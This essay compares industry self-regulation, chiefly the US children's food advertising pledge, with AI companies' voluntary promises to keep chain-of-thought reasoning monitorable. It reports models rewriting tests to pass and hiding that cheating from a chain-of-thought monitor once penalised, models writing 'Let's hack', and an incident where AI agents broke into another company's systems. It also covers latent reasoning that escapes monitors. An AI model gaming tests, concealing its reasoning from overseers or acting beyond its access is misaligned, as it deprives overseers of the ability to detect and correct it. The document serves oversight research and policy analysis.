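# When industry self-regulation holds up, and whether AI companies' promises to keep reasoning legible can last

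## How self-regulatory programmes work, and what legible AI reasoning is

A self-regulatory programme is a set of rules that companies in an industry adopt and run themselves, although no law requires them to. Chemical makers, nuclear plant operators and clothing brands have all run one. Typically a trade association writes a code, companies sign it, and the association, an outside auditor or the company itself checks whether they keep to it. Companies that build advanced AI models now face calls to make a similar promise about a model's reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. As long as this reasoning is legible, people can check it for signs that the model is cheating or is about to do harm. Several changes in how companies build models could make the text unreadable or leave little useful information in it.

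### Why companies write rules for themselves

A profit-seeking company has no obvious reason to pay to follow a rule that the law does not impose. A factory that pollutes a river does not pay for the fish that die downstream, and if it cleans its waste water out of goodwill, its costs will be higher than those of rivals that don't. The business scholar Lenox (2003) starts from this problem in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* and concludes that goodwill alone will rarely sustain self-regulation. Companies regulate themselves when outside pressure makes the damage expensive to them.

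The most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself is the threat of a law. An industry that can show legislators it polices its members may escape a stricter and costlier rule. Campaigners can also hurt companies directly, through boycotts that cut revenue, lawsuits that cost millions and protests that make it harder to get a permit for a new plant. Buyers may want evidence that their suppliers are improving. An accident can set off all of these pressures at once. In 1984 a disaster at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and shares in other chemical companies fell along with Union Carbide's. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so a company gained little protection by being careful on its own. American chemical makers responded as a group, with a programme called Responsible Care.

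Self-regulation sometimes makes the whole group richer. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* describes fishermen at Port Lincoln, Australia, who lowered their own catch limits and ended up with higher profits, lower costs and a healthier fishery. But a single boat that kept fishing at the old rate while the others cut back would presumably have profited even more.

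### Three ways a programme goes wrong

In an invented example, ten dye works stand on one river. After one of them poisons the fish, the government drafts a law that would cost each works $300,000 a year, but says it will drop the law if at least eight of the ten voluntarily fit filters. A filter costs $100,000 a year, so if all ten works fit one, each is $200,000 a year better off than under the law.

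But nine filters will satisfy the government as well as ten, so any one owner can stay out, save $100,000 and still escape the law. Benefiting from a common effort without sharing its cost is called free riding. If three owners do it, the scheme collapses and all ten pay $300,000 each. The scheme can still hold, because an owner who sees that exactly seven others have joined will fit a $100,000 filter rather than face a law that costs her $300,000. Lenox cites a model by the economists Segerson and Dawson with the same logic, in which some companies keep a programme going despite free riders, as long as membership costs them less than the regulation it holds off.

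Now suppose that every factory that signs up may display a badge without being inspected first. The badge is most valuable to the dirtiest factory on the river, which has the most lawsuits to fear and can now tell a court that it follows the industry's accepted practice. A clean factory with a good reputation gains much less. The programme may therefore fill up with the companies it was meant to reform. Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a programme to attract the members that most need its good name, often the worst performers.

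Finally, an owner can sign, display the badge and still switch the filter off at night. The association has few good remedies. Fines may bring it into conflict with competition law, and a member that dislikes its punishment can leave, while the association needs members to survive. This is why the Tuck School's account of what makes programmes work puts sanctions (penalties for members that break the rules) first and impartial compliance checks second.

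### The chain of thought

A language model produces text in pieces of roughly a word each. For each piece, the computation runs through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another before the model writes something down. People meet a similar limit when they multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, and most of them reach for paper. A reasoning model likewise writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The text it writes for itself in this way, before it acts or answers, is its chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, likens it to a scratchpad.

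*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, makes the argument more exactly. Nearly all leading models use a design called the transformer, in which information flows from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the written text, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought at some point.

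That explains why the text exists, but not why people can read it, since in principle the words could have become a private code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, offers a reason why this mostly hasn't happened. A model first learns to predict human writing. Later training rewards whatever reasoning leads to good answers, and for a system built on human writing, the most useful reasoning is likely to be in human language too. The same mechanism links what a model writes to what it does next. Once it has written that a task looks hard and that it will try skipping some of the tests, it is more likely to skip them than to make an honest repair.

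Another reason to look for misbehaviour in the chain of thought is that the usual training of reasoning models does not grade it. Developers train a model's answers to look helpful and harmless, so an intention that would reduce the model's reward if it appeared in the answer can still appear in the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues list phrases that models have written, such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage".

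Developers usually have a second model review the first one's actions, its reasoning, or both. Monitorability is how well such a monitor can detect misbehaviour. It depends on more than readable prose, because a clear chain of thought can still leave out important parts of the reasoning. Legible reasoning here means a chain of thought that people or other models can read and that reflects how the model reached its result.

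Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model might write down something incriminating. It may be unable to finish a hard task without writing out its reasoning, or it may tend to write it out even on easier tasks. Training can change that tendency, so the stronger case for monitoring relies on the model needing to write its reasoning out, and assumes that the worst harms take a lot of reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think this assumption likely holds for acts such as a model copying itself out of its developer's computers unnoticed, but do not claim it for every dangerous act.

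### What happened when researchers punished bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues tested both how useful the chain of thought is for monitoring and how easily a developer can spoil it. They first studied what was then OpenAI's most advanced model while it was still being trained on programming tasks. The model had found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work, and both spread to nearly every task. To detect this cheating, the researchers used GPT-4o, an older model that was weaker at programming. It flagged 60% of the cheats when it saw only the model's actions and outputs, and 95% when it could also read the reasoning.

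If a monitor is that good at spotting cheating, a developer might want to train against it, rewarding the model only when the monitor finds nothing wrong. The researchers tried this on a less advanced model, which had to repair code until failing tests passed. It could edit the tests, although its instructions forbade that. Under ordinary training, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly that it was doing so. The monitor, which read only the reasoning in this experiment, caught nearly every case. Under the new reward, the model produced more honest solutions and cheated less, but it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In a typical example, the model reasoned about which files to look at and what to double-check, then rewrote a test so that it passed trivially.

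The penalty helped early in training, producing a more capable model that cheated no more than before. The researchers could see the later problem only because they had built tasks in which they could detect cheating independently. Developers often have no such check in ordinary training, so the model would seem to them to have stopped cheating. The cheats were simple and needed little planning, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model could carry out something elaborate without writing about it. Baker and colleagues nonetheless advise developers to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is somewhat weaker or more expensive. They call this tradeoff a monitorability tax.

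### How legible reasoning could be lost

Developers adopted the chain of thought because it made models better at hard problems. By luck, it also lets people watch for misbehaviour, which *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes as "good fortune rather than inevitability". Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report, and likewise found that current oversight of AI depends on features that models happen to have, many of which are likely to erode.

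A developer can make a model's reasoning less useful for seeing how it reaches its answers, even unintentionally, through training that rewards reasoning for looking good. The same weights produce the model's reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to be inoffensive may also make the reasoning look inoffensive. If people who rate answers can see the reasoning, their preferences may shape it. Penalising long chains of thought to save money may lead the model to do some steps internally instead of writing them out.

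Reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article, reports the observations of Bronson Schoen, whose work at the safety organisation Apollo Research is largely reading models' chains of thought. He observed that words such as "craft", "illusions" and "marinade" became far more frequent as training went on. He estimates that they have roughly their English meaning about a third of the time, and that otherwise nobody can say what they mean. In one case, the phrase "disclaimer illusions" appeared in the middle of a mathematics problem, and then the mathematics resumed. Schoen thinks this happens because nothing in training requires the reasoning to be standard English. How much this matters for monitoring is less certain. OpenAI's *Evaluating Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) found that reinforcement learning, the stage of training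 in which such drift would occur, did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully at the scale then in use.

A more direct threat is latent reasoning, which a model carries out in its internal numbers without writing it out as text. A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, allows more of this by running some or all of its layers repeatedly before writing each word. If it has *L* layers and runs them all *T* times, its effective depth is *L* × *T*, so a small model with 48 layers and four loops has an effective depth of 192. This lets the model do more steps before it has to write anything.

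The evidence that looping by itself makes models hard to monitor is mixed. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) gave small looped models questions with a hint at the answer, and measured how reliably a monitor could tell from the reasoning that the model had used the hint. When one model was told to conceal the hint, its score on this measure for logic questions fell from 77.9% at four loops to 41.8% at eight. But the number of loops made little difference on five of the eight kinds of task, and looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. The models tested were far smaller than those the leading companies sell, so the result is weak evidence of what heavy looping would do in frontier models.

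Models may also come to need less written reasoning without any unusual design. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, another OpenAI study, found that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can work out without a chain of thought. Initial training is meant to improve prediction, so ordinary progress reduces the need for written reasoning, and the strongest case for monitoring depends on that need. The change can be large. In tests by the UK institute, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that reportedly uses recurrent depth, solved, without written working, problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier model, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

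The loss is not certain. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training aimed explicitly at monitorability improved it, even in models where it had already degraded. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training or hold up in a model that is actively evading its monitor.

### Why one company cannot settle the matter alone

To keep its models' reasoning legible, a company may have to reject a cheaper design that performs just as well, or keep paying for long chains of thought that a rival has learned to do without. The company itself gets some of the benefit of legible reasoning. For example, OpenAI's researchers used the monitor to find and fix faults in their own training tasks.

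But much of the benefit goes to others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*). Hugging Face would have benefited from that monitoring without paying for it.

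Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe the result as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept to monitorable designs, yet each may abandon them for fear that a competitor will do so first. Davies and Bearman similarly find that most leading developers appear to value monitorability, but that each may be reluctant to make sacrifices for it without some assurance that the others are doing the same.

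The AI case is worse in one respect than the invented river, where eight filters out of ten were enough. If nine AI developers keep their models' reasoning legible and the tenth does not, the tenth's model can still do serious harm, and the other nine will have made sacrifices without preventing it.

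## Find out exactly what has been promised

A company can follow the exact wording of a voluntary promise without doing what the public thought it had promised. Much depends on which companies the text binds, what they must do and by when, who judges compliance, and what would excuse them. American food companies' pledge on advertising to children is a good example because researchers have been checking it since 2009.

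### A pledge that companies kept

At Congress's request, the Institute of Medicine studied food advertising and concluded in 2006 that it influences what children like, ask for and eat. The Institute advised food companies to shift the marketing they aimed at children towards healthier products, and said that Congress should legislate if they didn't. Later that year a group of large companies launched the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative. In early 2009 it had fifteen members, including Kellogg, Coca-Cola and McDonald's. Members promised to advertise only "better-for-you" products to children under 12, or not to advertise to them at all.

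At first, each company in the programme wrote its own definition of "better-for-you", as Kunkel, McKinley and Wright (2009) explain in *The Impact of Industry Self-Regulation on the Nutritional Quality of Foods Advertised*. Kellogg's definition allowed at most 200 calories, 12 grams of added sugar and 2 grams of saturated fat per serving, according to WGBH's *Promises, Promises* (2015).

Kunkel's team recorded 70.5 hours of children's programmes on seven networks in early 2009. Although an advocacy group, Children Now, commissioned the study, the team graded the advertised foods on a US government scale for parents. The scale has three grades: "Go" foods for any time, "Slow" foods for a few times a week at most, and "Whoa" foods for special occasions. Whoa foods made up 68.5% of the members' advertisements and Go foods less than 1%. Counting all companies, a child would have seen one advertisement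 for a Go food and 55 for Whoa foods in ten hours of viewing.

Four years later, the advertised foods were no healthier. *Evaluating Industry Self-Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (Kunkel, Castonguay and Filer, 2015) compared 625 food advertisements from 2007 with 354 from 2013. Whoa foods accounted for 79.4% of them in 2007, according to Healthy Eating Research's summary of the study, and 80.5% in 2013. Yet the study also found "complete conformity with company pledges", as quoted by WGBH.

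The programme's director, Elaine Kolish, disputed the grading. She pointed out that some cereals once had 15 grams of sugar per serving, and that companies could now advertise a cereal to children only if it had 10 grams or less. Both sides may be right, since a cereal can lose a third of its sugar and still be poor nutritionally.

The pledge also covered only programmes and websites where children under 12 made up at least 35% of the audience. If ten million people watch a talent show and two million of them are children, children are only 20% of the audience, so an advertisement for sweets during the show does not count as aimed at them. The same advertisement would count if it ran during a cartoon with 200,000 viewers, nearly all of them children.

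UConn Rudd Center's *FACTS 2017* (2017) found that children saw about half as many of the members' advertisements on children's television in 2016 as in 2007, and that members advertised only permitted brands there. But children also watch other television, and more than half of all the members' television advertisements they saw in 2016 were for brands the companies had pledged not to aim at them. The average child aged 6 to 11 saw 1,443 advertisements for those brands that year, or about four a day.

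Companies outside the programme had promised nothing, and some of them advertised more as the members cut back. Children aged 6 to 11 saw 23% more television advertisements from seven such companies in 2016 than in 2007. Preschoolers saw more advertisements that year for Chuck E. Cheese's, a restaurant chain that had not joined, than for any other brand.

### What changed when the wording got tighter

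The programme responded to its critics. In 2014 it replaced the companies' own nutrition criteria with uniform ones, which it revised in 2020, and it later lowered the audience threshold from 35% to 30%. The first uniform criteria were still lenient. Schermbeck and Powell (2015), in *Nutrition Recommendations and the Children's Food and Beverage Advertising Initiative's 2014 Approved...*, found that 214 of the 407 products the programme then approved for advertising to children exceeded the limits on fat, sugar or salt that a working group of federal agencies had recommended.

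The best evidence that the later wording did some good comes from television ratings. Powell, Leider and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Advertising on Television*, used data from a national sample of about 41,000 households to track what children saw between 2013 and 2022. Of the members' food and drink advertisements that 6- to 11-year-olds saw on children's programmes, the share for products high in fat, sugar or salt fell from 94.6% to 51.0%. For non-members, it fell only from 89.8% to 79.3%. The difference suggests that the uniform criteria had an effect, though new food-labelling rules may also have led companies to cut sugar.

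By 2022, however, children's programmes accounted for only 5% of the food advertisements that this age group saw. Across all programmes, 68.9% of the members' food and drink advertisements were still for unhealthy products. Children saw far fewer food advertisements of any kind, 1,046 a year compared with 4,860 in 2013, but not all of that drop was due to the pledge, because they were also watching much less television. Between 2013 and 2016, for example, 6- to 11-year-olds saw 13% fewer advertisements and spent 20% less time watching.

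Even a stricter list of approved products left companies free to choose which ones to advertise. *Are U.S. food and beverage companies now advertising healthy products to children* (Jensen, Fleming-Milici and Harris, 2023) found that 99.8% of members' advertisements on children's channels in 2021 were for brands on the list. Yogurts made up more than half of the approved foods but 2% of the food advertisements children saw from members, while cereals made up 13% of the approved foods and 62% of the advertisements. On a nutrition scale from 0 to 100, where higher is healthier, the approved foods that companies advertised had a median score of 47, compared with 72 for those they didn't advertise. British rules forbid advertising any food that scores 62 or less to children.

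The pledge had some value, but its record is mixed. Members changed what they advertised on children's programmes, mostly after they lost the right to set their own criteria, but they changed little that the text did not restrict.

### What AI developers have said about reasoning

A promise to keep reasoning "monitorable" has the same weakness as a promise to advertise "better-for-you" food if each company decides what the word means. A promise might also cover the models a company sells but not those it uses internally, or rule out one kind of training but allow another that does similar damage.

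The best-known text on the subject, a position paper that Korbak and colleagues published in July 2025, contains no promise. They state on its first page that the views are their own and not necessarily those of their employers. They ask developers to build tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (developers' reports on new models) and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

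The paper's recommendations are mildly worded. Developers should "consider" monitorability alongside other measures. If a new architecture would make the chain of thought unmonitorable, they "might consider whether to proceed". If they then deploy the model, they should document the decision in the system card. A developer could follow this advice and still switch to latent reasoning, and it would not have to document the decision if it used the model only inside the company.

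Korbak and colleagues deliberately chose soft wording, warning that "firm commitments" to preserve the chain of thought as it is now could block better safety methods. One such method may be process supervision, in which developers reward a model for how it reasons as well as for its answer. If this made models much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, a developer might be right to use it, but a rigid promise would forbid it. This is a good argument against an absolute ban, but a weaker one for leaving the matter to each developer's discretion, because outsiders then cannot tell whether a company gave up monitorability to make its model safer or cheaper.

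The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own non-profit industry association, has since given similar advice. Its members at the end of 2024 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). On 27 January 2026 the Forum's *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended four "industry norms". Developers should treat monitorability as a key safety feature and publish tests of it. "All else equal", they should also prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need a written chain of thought for long reasoning.

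The phrase "all else equal" removes most of what the last two norms might have required. If two designs cost the same and perform equally well, a developer gives up nothing by choosing the one with legible reasoning. The hard case is a looped model that is cheaper or more capable, because then all else is not equal. The Forum goes a little further in explaining its norm on key safety features, saying that developers might turn down a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. But it adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and again gives process supervision as an example.

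The preference for monitorable architectures also applies only "until interpretability methods can provide similar levels of insight". These are methods for reading a model's internal numbers directly. The condition is sensible, since nobody needs the written text if there is a better way to see into the model. But the Forum doesn't specify a test for when interpretability is good enough, or who would apply it. It also declines to recommend that companies publish their models' chains of thought, because public scrutiny might push developers to tidy them up, and this leaves outsiders with less to check.

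OpenAI's own statement goes further than the joint texts. Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety* quotes the company as referring, in its GPT-5 system card, to "our commitment to keep our reasoning models' CoTs as monitorable as possible" (CoT is short for chain of thought). This is the only one of these statements in which a company calls its position on reasoning a commitment. But "as possible" sets no minimum. If monitorability fell by half from one model to the next, OpenAI could say that no better result had been possible, and outsiders would have little basis to dispute this.

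OpenAI's more concrete internal rule is not to supervise the chain of thought, which means not grading it during training. In December 2025 OpenAI described the chain of thought as a space where a model "can think whatever it wants and not be punished". This rule is easier to apply than a promise to do as well as possible, because the people who run the training know whether the reward depends on the reasoning. Outsiders don't know, and the company can change the rule when it likes. The rule also covers only one of the threats to legible reasoning, since OpenAI could follow it and still build a model that does most of its reasoning without writing anything down.

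In the same statement, OpenAI called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability "as long as possible". It said it planned to use its monitorability tests "to inform future modeling and data decisions", and that accepting a monitorability tax "may become necessary" when models do higher-stakes work. These are statements of intention, and they set no score below which OpenAI would hold a model back.

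Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta co-wrote the 2025 paper, and Anthropic, Google and Meta belonged to the Forum, but neither fact binds the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, credits Google DeepMind with "monitoring commitments" and Meta with provisions on loss of control. A commitment to monitor models doesn't necessarily require a company to keep their reasoning useful for monitoring.

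The joint texts bind xAI and the Chinese developers even less. The 2025 paper lists no author or named endorser employed by these companies, and none of the companies belonged to the Forum at the end of 2024. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a safety framework by June 2026, so they had no framework that could contain a promise about reasoning. Any of these companies may have made statements elsewhere. If they haven't, then like Chuck E. Cheese's, they are free to do what the members have agreed to avoid.

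| Statement | Date | Whom it binds | Operative words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | July 2025 | Nobody | Developers should "consider" monitorability | Research advice |
| GPT-5 system card, as quoted by Quantum Zeitgeist | 2025 | OpenAI | "as monitorable as possible" | Public statement |
| Rule against supervising the chain of thought | In use by December 2025 | OpenAI's own staff | Do not reward or punish the reasoning | Internal rule |
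| OpenAI's plans for its monitorability tests | December 2025 | OpenAI, loosely | "inform future modeling and data decisions" | Public statement |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | January 2026 | Nobody | "All else equal, prefer" | Industry advice |

These statements all predate the White House accord of September 2026, and none is a commitment that others can test. To make a testable commitment, a company would have to name a measure, set a minimum result, and let somebody else see the evidence.

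### How earlier AI promises turned out

AI companies have made other voluntary promises, and how well they have kept them gives a rough idea of what to expect. In 2023 fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and reporting what models can and cannot do.

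Wang and colleagues divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company met them. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. On the security of model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, and doesn't show that the company broke its word. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights, so 53% could be too low. But some of the scoring was generous. Many companies got full marks for watermarking sound and images because they make no models that produce either. All sixteen met the indicator on reporting their models' capabilities, which they had a commercial reason to do anyway.

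The wording of the commitments also caused problems. One commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers had to devise their own test of what that meant. The first version, from July 2023, covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company slightly behind the leader could release a new model that the commitments didn't cover. The version for companies that joined in September closed that gap by comparing each new model with the company's own best one.

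Forum members averaged 74% on these commitments, compared with 41% for the other signatories. That is mildly encouraging for legible reasoning, since the Forum's members include several of the developers that matter most. But the difference doesn't show that membership made companies behave better, because the members were also among the largest AI developers, and companies that already did this kind of work may have been more willing to join.

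The promises companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 had tougher wording. Each signatory agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining how it would stay below them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risks below the thresholds. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, as with the food pledge.

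Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more joined later. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept their promises. By December, a year and a half after the summit, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not, even though publishing a document is about the easiest part of the Seoul promise to check and probably one of the easiest to keep.

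The published frameworks left a lot unspecified. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. The grades also measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. But a company that adopted the best existing practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could promise far more than they do without inventing anything new.

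Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Some commitments had weakened between versions of a framework without a clear justification. When a company doesn't publish a record of its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether it weakened a commitment because it learned something or because it became less willing to keep it.

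The largest retreat came in 2026. The Future of Life Institute reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous thresholds. It named version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, as one of the revisions. Some of the companies now make their pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to discount the institute's grades more than its report of the revisions, which anyone can check against the companies' published frameworks.

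One company's restraint may achieve little if its competitors carry on, which is an argument for making a pledge depend on what they do. But a company that relies on this reasoning should say so when it makes the pledge, and specify what a competitor would have to do to release it from that commitment. Otherwise readers will take the pledge as unconditional and learn of the condition only when the company invokes it. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards fall across the whole industry.

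When an AI company makes a new promise, a fair starting estimate is roughly even odds that it will visibly do what it said. This is based on the White House average of 53% and the twelve frameworks from twenty Seoul signatories. The odds are better for the leading developers. They are worse for a promise that would make a company fall behind its rivals, given that four leading developers retreated from their pledges to pause. Four cases are not many, though, and a pause is about the largest sacrifice an AI company can promise. How far the same pessimism should extend to legible reasoning depends on how much companies would have to sacrifice to preserve it.

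## Work out what keeping the promise costs

Keeping reasoning legible might cost an AI company almost nothing or put it far behind its rivals. The published evidence doesn't settle which, but it does show where the costs arise. A short calculation shows how large they can grow before a company does better by breaking its promise.

### Four costs under one name

The monitorability tax is the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to keep its models monitorable. Researchers have used the term for different things. Baker and colleagues used it for what a developer loses by not training a model's reasoning directly. OpenAI later used it for the extra computing needed to run a smaller model that reasons for longer. Delaney and colleagues, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compare everything the developer gives up with the benefit to society.

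Keeping the promise has four main downsides for a developer. The developer gives up cheaper computing if it avoids latent reasoning, and some performance if it leaves the reasoning ungraded in training. Testing whether a new model is still monitorable takes time, and the monitors cost money.

### How much computing it costs

Recurrent depth, which runs a model's layers repeatedly, may not save money. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses...* that the technique can make models considerably more efficient, using less computing for each prompt. But the Chinese broker Huatai Securities expects it to increase the computing used for each word and so raise demand for computing power, according to Yicai's *华泰证券：GPT-6 Astra发布，Loop Transformer或打开新Scaling路径* (2026).

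Both can be right. Suppose a looped model does twice as much computing per word but writes only a third as many words of reasoning. It then uses two-thirds as much computing for the whole task. In this example, the entire saving comes from reasoning the model no longer writes down, so a developer couldn't have both the saving and the text.

The most careful measurements come from small models. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models that each ran 20 layers per word. An ordinary model had 20 different layers, while one kind of looped model had only eight: two at the start, two at the end, and four in the middle that it ran four times. At the same width, the two did about as much computing per word, but the looped model had fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

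Running a block of layers *r* times was worth about as much as having *r*^0.46 different blocks, so four loops were worth 1.9 blocks but took as much computing as four. A looped model with 410 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much computing to train as an ordinary one with a billion. On this measure the tax is negative, because an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text could have matched the looped model's quality with a little under 60% of the computing.

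That result may not carry over to the models companies sell. When Schwethelm and colleagues improved the connections between loops, the exponent rose from about 0.46 to 0.65, so better engineering can narrow the gap. They also found no consistent difference on mathematics and reasoning tasks at this scale, and they consider the effect on reasoning unresolved. They summarise earlier comparisons, using equal amounts of computing, in which looped models did worse on factual knowledge but matched or beat ordinary models on reasoning, where leading AI companies compete hardest.

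*Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) got a result more favourable to looping because it held different things constant. The looped and ordinary models had the same number of parameters and the same training text, but the looped ones used more computing power. At 1.3 billion parameters, the looped model scored 2.99 points higher on standard tests and reached up to 87.5% of the quality of an ordinary model twice its size. This is useful on a phone, where memory is scarce, but less so for a company short of computing power. The benefit of running extra loops after training also levelled off.

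Neither study measures how much less a looped frontier model has to write to solve a hard problem, which is the saving that matters most here. Huginn and Ouro, two looped models that other researchers scaled up to around 3 billion parameters, often match much larger ordinary models, but training them takes proportionally more computation. No published figure shows how much OpenAI saved by using recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra.

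At the low end, *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes building a model from separate modules so that developers can keep dangerous abilities apart from the rest. It suggests that similar approaches carry a penalty of only a few percentage points. That figure is closer to a guess than a measurement, and the design might also need more parameters and expensive data labelling.

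A developer can also make a model easier to monitor without changing the architecture, by running a smaller model that reasons more instead of a large one that reasons little. OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computing used in initial training by a factor of about 100 and keeping later training the same, and compared their monitorability at equal ability. Switching to a smaller model with more reasoning took more computing and slightly reduced ability, but made the model far easier to monitor. OpenAI didn't count the time a user spends waiting for the longer answer. It also trained each model only once and tested ability on tasks close to those in training, so the tradeoff could be worse on unfamiliar work.

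### Performance, delay and monitors

Developers can't easily measure how much performance they give up by not grading a model's reasoning, because some of the improvement from grading isn't real. For example, the model that Baker and colleagues penalised for bad thoughts seemed more honest than it was.

Ability and monitorability also don't trade off at a steady rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found a weak link between them in small open models, and its direction varied by model and subject. In one small model, training on following instructions produced high monitorability but substantially worse performance. *Monitorability Is Trainable* suggests that developers may be able to reduce this loss of performance, since its method improves monitorability without feedback from a particular monitor. A model trained this way has less opportunity to learn to fool that monitor, although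 it may still fail under a different one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes steps that delayed the model's internal use. Astra first went through alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted use before most staff could have it as a coding agent. OpenAI also paused work that didn't comply with the new safeguards. The card doesn't report how long these steps took. Astra's hacking ability and the Hugging Face incident were among the reasons for them, so only part of the delay came from keeping reasoning legible.

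The cost of delay also depends on when a developer decides. If it learns that a design is unmonitorable only after a full training run, it must either waste the run or break its promise. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that stopping early is cheaper, and proposes that companies test promising prototypes as well as the models they release.

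OpenAI's system card gives no figure for the monitors either. OpenAI monitors all the work Astra does with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A weaker monitor such as GPT-4o costs less to run, but OpenAI later found in tests that larger monitors, and monitors that reasoned for longer, generally did better. A careful company would monitor its models' actions even if their reasoning were unreadable, so only the additional cost of reading the reasoning counts toward the tax.

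Redwood Research wants companies to publish how they plan to trade off performance against monitorability, and roughly what share of their research computing and staff goes to designs that could allow more latent reasoning. That share would be indirect evidence of how much performance a company gives up by keeping reasoning legible, because a company that puts a third of its researchers on such designs presumably expects to gain a lot from them.

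### When breaking the promise pays

A company deciding whether to break its promise will consider how much it would gain by escaping the tax while its rivals still bear it, and that gain can be larger than the tax itself. All the figures in the following example are invented.

In a hypothetical case, two AI companies have promised to keep their models' reasoning legible, and one secretly switches to a design that reasons internally. It saves $100 million a quarter in computing, cuts its prices, and earns another $200 million a quarter from the customers it wins. Its gain is $300 million a quarter, or *g* = 3 in units of $100 million.

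After *L* quarters the other company notices and switches too. The first company keeps its saving on computing but loses the extra customers. Both companies now find it harder to catch their models misbehaving, and the resulting accidents, lost sales and stricter rules cost each of them $300 million a quarter. The first company is therefore $200 million a quarter worse off than if both had kept the promise, so its loss is *l* = 2.

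The remaining number is the discount factor, *d*, which is how much the company values a dollar next quarter compared with a dollar today. If *d* is 0.9, a dollar next quarter is worth 90 cents today, and a dollar in two quarters is worth 81 cents. Interest rates alone would not make *d* that low. It mostly reflects the chance that the competition will still be going next quarter, since a company may expect a rival to win outright or a government to step in. On that reading, a company with *d* = 0.9 expects the competition to last about ten quarters, and one with *d* = 0.8 expects about five.

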